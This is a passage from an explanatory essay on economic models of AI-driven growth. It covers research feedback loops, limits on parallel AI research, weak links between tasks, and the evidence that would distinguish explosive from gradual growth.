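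He proposes that there is a maximum amount of usable research effort at any moment. Part of the limit comes from experiments whose steps must happen in order. More chips allow more experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods make each one finish sooner. The rest comes from coordination, since a million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. They also can't try every possible design at once, because even if each parameter of a 10-trillion-parameter model could take only two values, there would be too many versions to store, let alone test.

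Tools and methods can raise the limit. Trammell gives the example of software that coordinates a team of AI agents, and calls such tools parallelization technology. The effect of automating research then depends on how fast the limit rises. If it rises at least as fast as research effort, the usual result holds. If it rises more slowly than research effort but faster than technology, growth still explodes, but more slowly. If it rises only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

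In a simplified version of the model, suppose λ is 1, β is 0.5 and software efficiency is initially growing at 100 percent a year. If the limit is already holding research back and rises by 1 percent for each 1 percent of progress, efficiency becomes infinite after two years. If the limit rises by only 0.75 percent, this takes four years. If it rises by 0.5 percent, growth stays at 100 percent a year, and if it rises by less, growth slows.

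Past growth is weak evidence about this limit. Trammell thinks a shortage of research inputs was usually the tighter constraint. US research effort also took about 70 years to grow 23-fold, which left plenty of time to set up new laboratories and journals. AI could bring a similar increase within months. It could also raise the limit all at once, because copies of an AI system can share code and results without years of training. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

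The limit applies to the number of researchers, so AI could still speed up research by having better judgement than humans about what to try.

### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research productivity rises 9 percent for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Whether that is enough for AI progress to speed up by itself depends on how much harder each new point is to gain than the last. With λ at 1, progress accelerates if each point takes 6 percent more research than the one before, because the 9 percent productivity gain more than offsets the increase. If each point takes 12 percent more, progress slows unless the company adds people or chips.

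Nobody has a good estimate of that second number for the index, because companies have been adding people and chips the whole time. The 9 percent figure is also only as reliable as the engineers' own reports, so it can't show whether the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

### When machines also do the ordinary work

A technology with a β of 3 can still accelerate if output pays for more researchers. In Solow's model, 1 percent better technology eventually raises output by 1.5 percent, because the economy invests part of the gain. More generally, the increase is 1/(1−α) percent, where α is capital's share of income. If research gets a constant share of output, research effort rises by the same amount, so growth accelerates when

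λ / (1 − α) > β

With λ at 1 and β at 3, the left side of the condition for accelerating growth is 1.5 today, and it would need to exceed 3. If AI and robots took over enough tasks to raise capital's share from 1/3 to more than 2/3, growth would accelerate even if people still did some of the work. This assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between capital and labour.

If machines take over everything, α is 1 and growth accelerates for any positive λ, however large β is. Output is then proportional to capital, as in the AK model, except that technology now improves:

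output = A K

growth of K = i A − d

where i is the share of output that the economy reinvests and d is the share of capital that wears out each year. In Jones's model, long-run growth depends on population growth, because people do the research. Here the researchers are machines, so a richer economy can build more of them, and better technology lets it build them faster.

Suppose each unit of capital (robots, chips, factories and power stations) produces 0.5 units of output a year, the economy reinvests 20 percent of output, and 5 percent of capital wears out each year. If λ is 1, β is 3 and research stays a constant share of output, growth develops as follows.

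| Year | Growth of capital | Growth of technology | Growth of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
| 10 | 8% | 2.8% | 11% |
| 20 | 13% | 4% | 17% |
| 30 | 26% | 8% | 34% |

In the equations, output becomes infinite about a decade later. The pace depends heavily on how fast the economy can build capital. If it reinvested only 10 percent of output, the new capital would at first just replace what wore out. If permits, mines or construction kept capital from growing by more than 10 percent a year, output growth would level off at 15 percent.

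Factories for one product can multiply very quickly, as American penicillin plants did during the Second World War, but those plants had priority for materials, and an economy can't give every industry priority at once. British capital never grew by more than about 3 percent a year during the Industrial Revolution. The Soviet Union is a more encouraging comparison than it first seems, because machines that can replace workers would remove one possible cause of its slowdown. They would not fix the weak incentives for managers to adopt better methods.

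Erdil and Besiroglu weighed this kind of argument in a 2023 review of explosive growth from AI. They found it plausible that AI able to replace human labour broadly could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast as it does now, but thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks in production. Their case relies on growth models in which output rises more than proportionally when labour, capital and ideas all increase. Those models fit the past reasonably well, but in the past people could not manufacture workers.

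Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek combine the loops in a 2026 model. Tadepalli describes it as treating AI as one sector of an economy-wide feedback loop, in which inventions in one sector help others. Loops that are too weak to accelerate growth separately can do so together. Suppose λ/β for software is 0.8, so the software loop fades on its own. If each 1 percent improvement in software also leads, through better chip design and higher revenue, to 0.3 percent more computing power, research effort rises by 1.3 percent instead of 1. Multiplying 0.8 by 1.3 gives 1.04, just enough for growth to accelerate. The results of such a model depend on β in every sector it includes and on the spillovers between sectors, which are hard to measure.

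Erdil and Barnett argue that the economic loop matters more than automated research, partly because research contributed little to past American productivity growth. That contribution was about 0.5 percentage points a year, according to the latest figures. Suppose AI multiplied the number of researchers by ten with the same equipment, and research output rose 2.7- to 5-fold, as in the earlier example. With λ at 1, productivity growth would rise from 2 percent a year to between 2.9 and 4 percent, then fall back as ideas became harder to find. So they seem right that automating research alone wouldn't cause explosive growth across the whole economy.

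This argument is weaker for AI software. Research's past contribution is an average for an economy with a β of about 3, whereas β for software may be below 1. If the software loop accelerates, it could quickly produce AI that can do ordinary jobs, and automated research would then have started the economic loop.

### Weak links in the whole economy

Jones and Tonetti include both goods and research in one model and still get slow growth for decades, because they assume that tasks are poor substitutes for each other. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of GDP, and nothing else changes, GDP rises by a factor of

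(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, unlimited free software would raise GDP by only 2 percent. By one estimate, all work that can be done remotely on a computer accounts for about a third of GDP. An unlimited supply of that work would raise GDP by 19 percent if σ is 0.3, raise it by 50 percent if σ is 0.5, and more than triple it if σ is 0.75.

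"Nothing else changes" is a strong assumption, because the accountants and programmers whom AI replaced would presumably do other work. If all the people and equipment freed from these tasks moved to the other two-thirds of the economy and were equally productive there, that part of the economy would have 50 percent more workers and equipment. GDP would then rise by nearly 80 percent instead of 19 percent. Retraining an accountant as an electrician takes years, so the initial gain would be closer to 19 percent.

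Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did 33 percent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. If no further tasks had switched to machines after 1950, at least 87 percent of the TFP growth since then would not have happened, however much the existing machines improved. In their long-run projections, which use a λ of 1 and a β of 3, automation produces ideas that lead to more automation.

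Whether growth explodes in their model depends on the product of two numbers. The first is λ/β, which is 1/3. The second is the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when the stock of ideas rises by 1 percent, once automation and investment have responded. If machines keep improving at the historical rate, the second number is about 2.8 and the product is 0.95. Growth then speeds up towards a limit of 19 percent a year, but takes far more than a century to get close to it. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, the product is 2.06 and growth explodes.

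In the March 2026 version, income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher in the historical scenario than if growth had stayed at 2 percent, down from 19 percent in the January version. In the computer scenario, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. In May, Charles Jones presented a version with slightly faster growth in both scenarios. According to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), that version uses a σ of 0.2, and growth in its faster scenario reaches 13 percent by 2040.

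Computers are good evidence for weak links. Charles Jones notes that a phone now has 100 million times as many transistors as a person could carry in the early 1970s, yet information technology's share of American output has stayed below 5 percent since 1985. If computing easily replaced other inputs, its share should have grown a lot as its price collapsed.

The automation figures are much less solid. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines did in each period, and they call this a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If automation happened at half the speed ChatGPT reported, that lower bound drops to 0.1 points.

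Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. It predicts that robots will match a typical human at general labour around 2030, because AI can now carry over what it learns from one task to another, which earlier machines couldn't do. After that, inputs such as energy would be scarce, and σ between human and automated tasks would no longer matter. This fits the model, in which growth explodes once the last task is automated, so the dispute is mostly about dates. But σ would still matter for energy if the economy couldn't expand the supply quickly. And the evidence for 2030 comes largely from tests of cognitive tasks and early results on robot dexterity. Early results can long precede wide use, as with self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the American defence research agency, held its 2005 race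 for them.

### What would count against each view

The strongest test of whether software could take off by itself would be a period in which an AI company's number of chips stopped growing while AI did more and more of its research. If algorithmic progress still slowed down, that would be the best evidence against such a takeoff, and it would mean that either β is too high or experiments are the bottleneck. If progress kept speeding up, a low σ between researchers and compute would be hard to defend. The test has to last more than a year, because a feedback loop that is about to fade looks much like one that is about to accelerate.

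Trammell suggests a cheaper test for his limit. Researchers could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed time. If a thousand agents made much faster progress than a hundred, the limit would be too far away to matter soon. If the extra agents mostly repeated each other's work, researchers could improve the coordination tools and measure how far the limit moved. The fixed time matters because the problem also gets harder over a longer period, and that effect (β) would look like a limit on working in parallel.

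Erdil and Barnett's view would be hard to defend if productivity accelerated sharply across the economy while AI was still doing few jobs outside research. It would be evidence against the economic loop if robots and AI were doing a large share of ordinary work but the stock of factories, chips and power stations was growing no faster than before. In that case, permits or scarce materials would be limiting growth, as Erdil and Besiroglu feared.

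Jones and Tonetti point to capital's share of income as the number to watch. In their historical scenario it settles just under 40 percent, because machines become cheap about as fast as they take over new tasks. A sustained rise to 50 or 60 percent, or growth in income per person of 4 or 5 percent a year in the 2030s, would mean that machines were taking over weak links much faster than in the past. Bayesian Investor's forecast will be easier to check. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some jobs for decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, while Bayesian Investor expects AI to outdo people by about 2030 at any such job that growth depends on.
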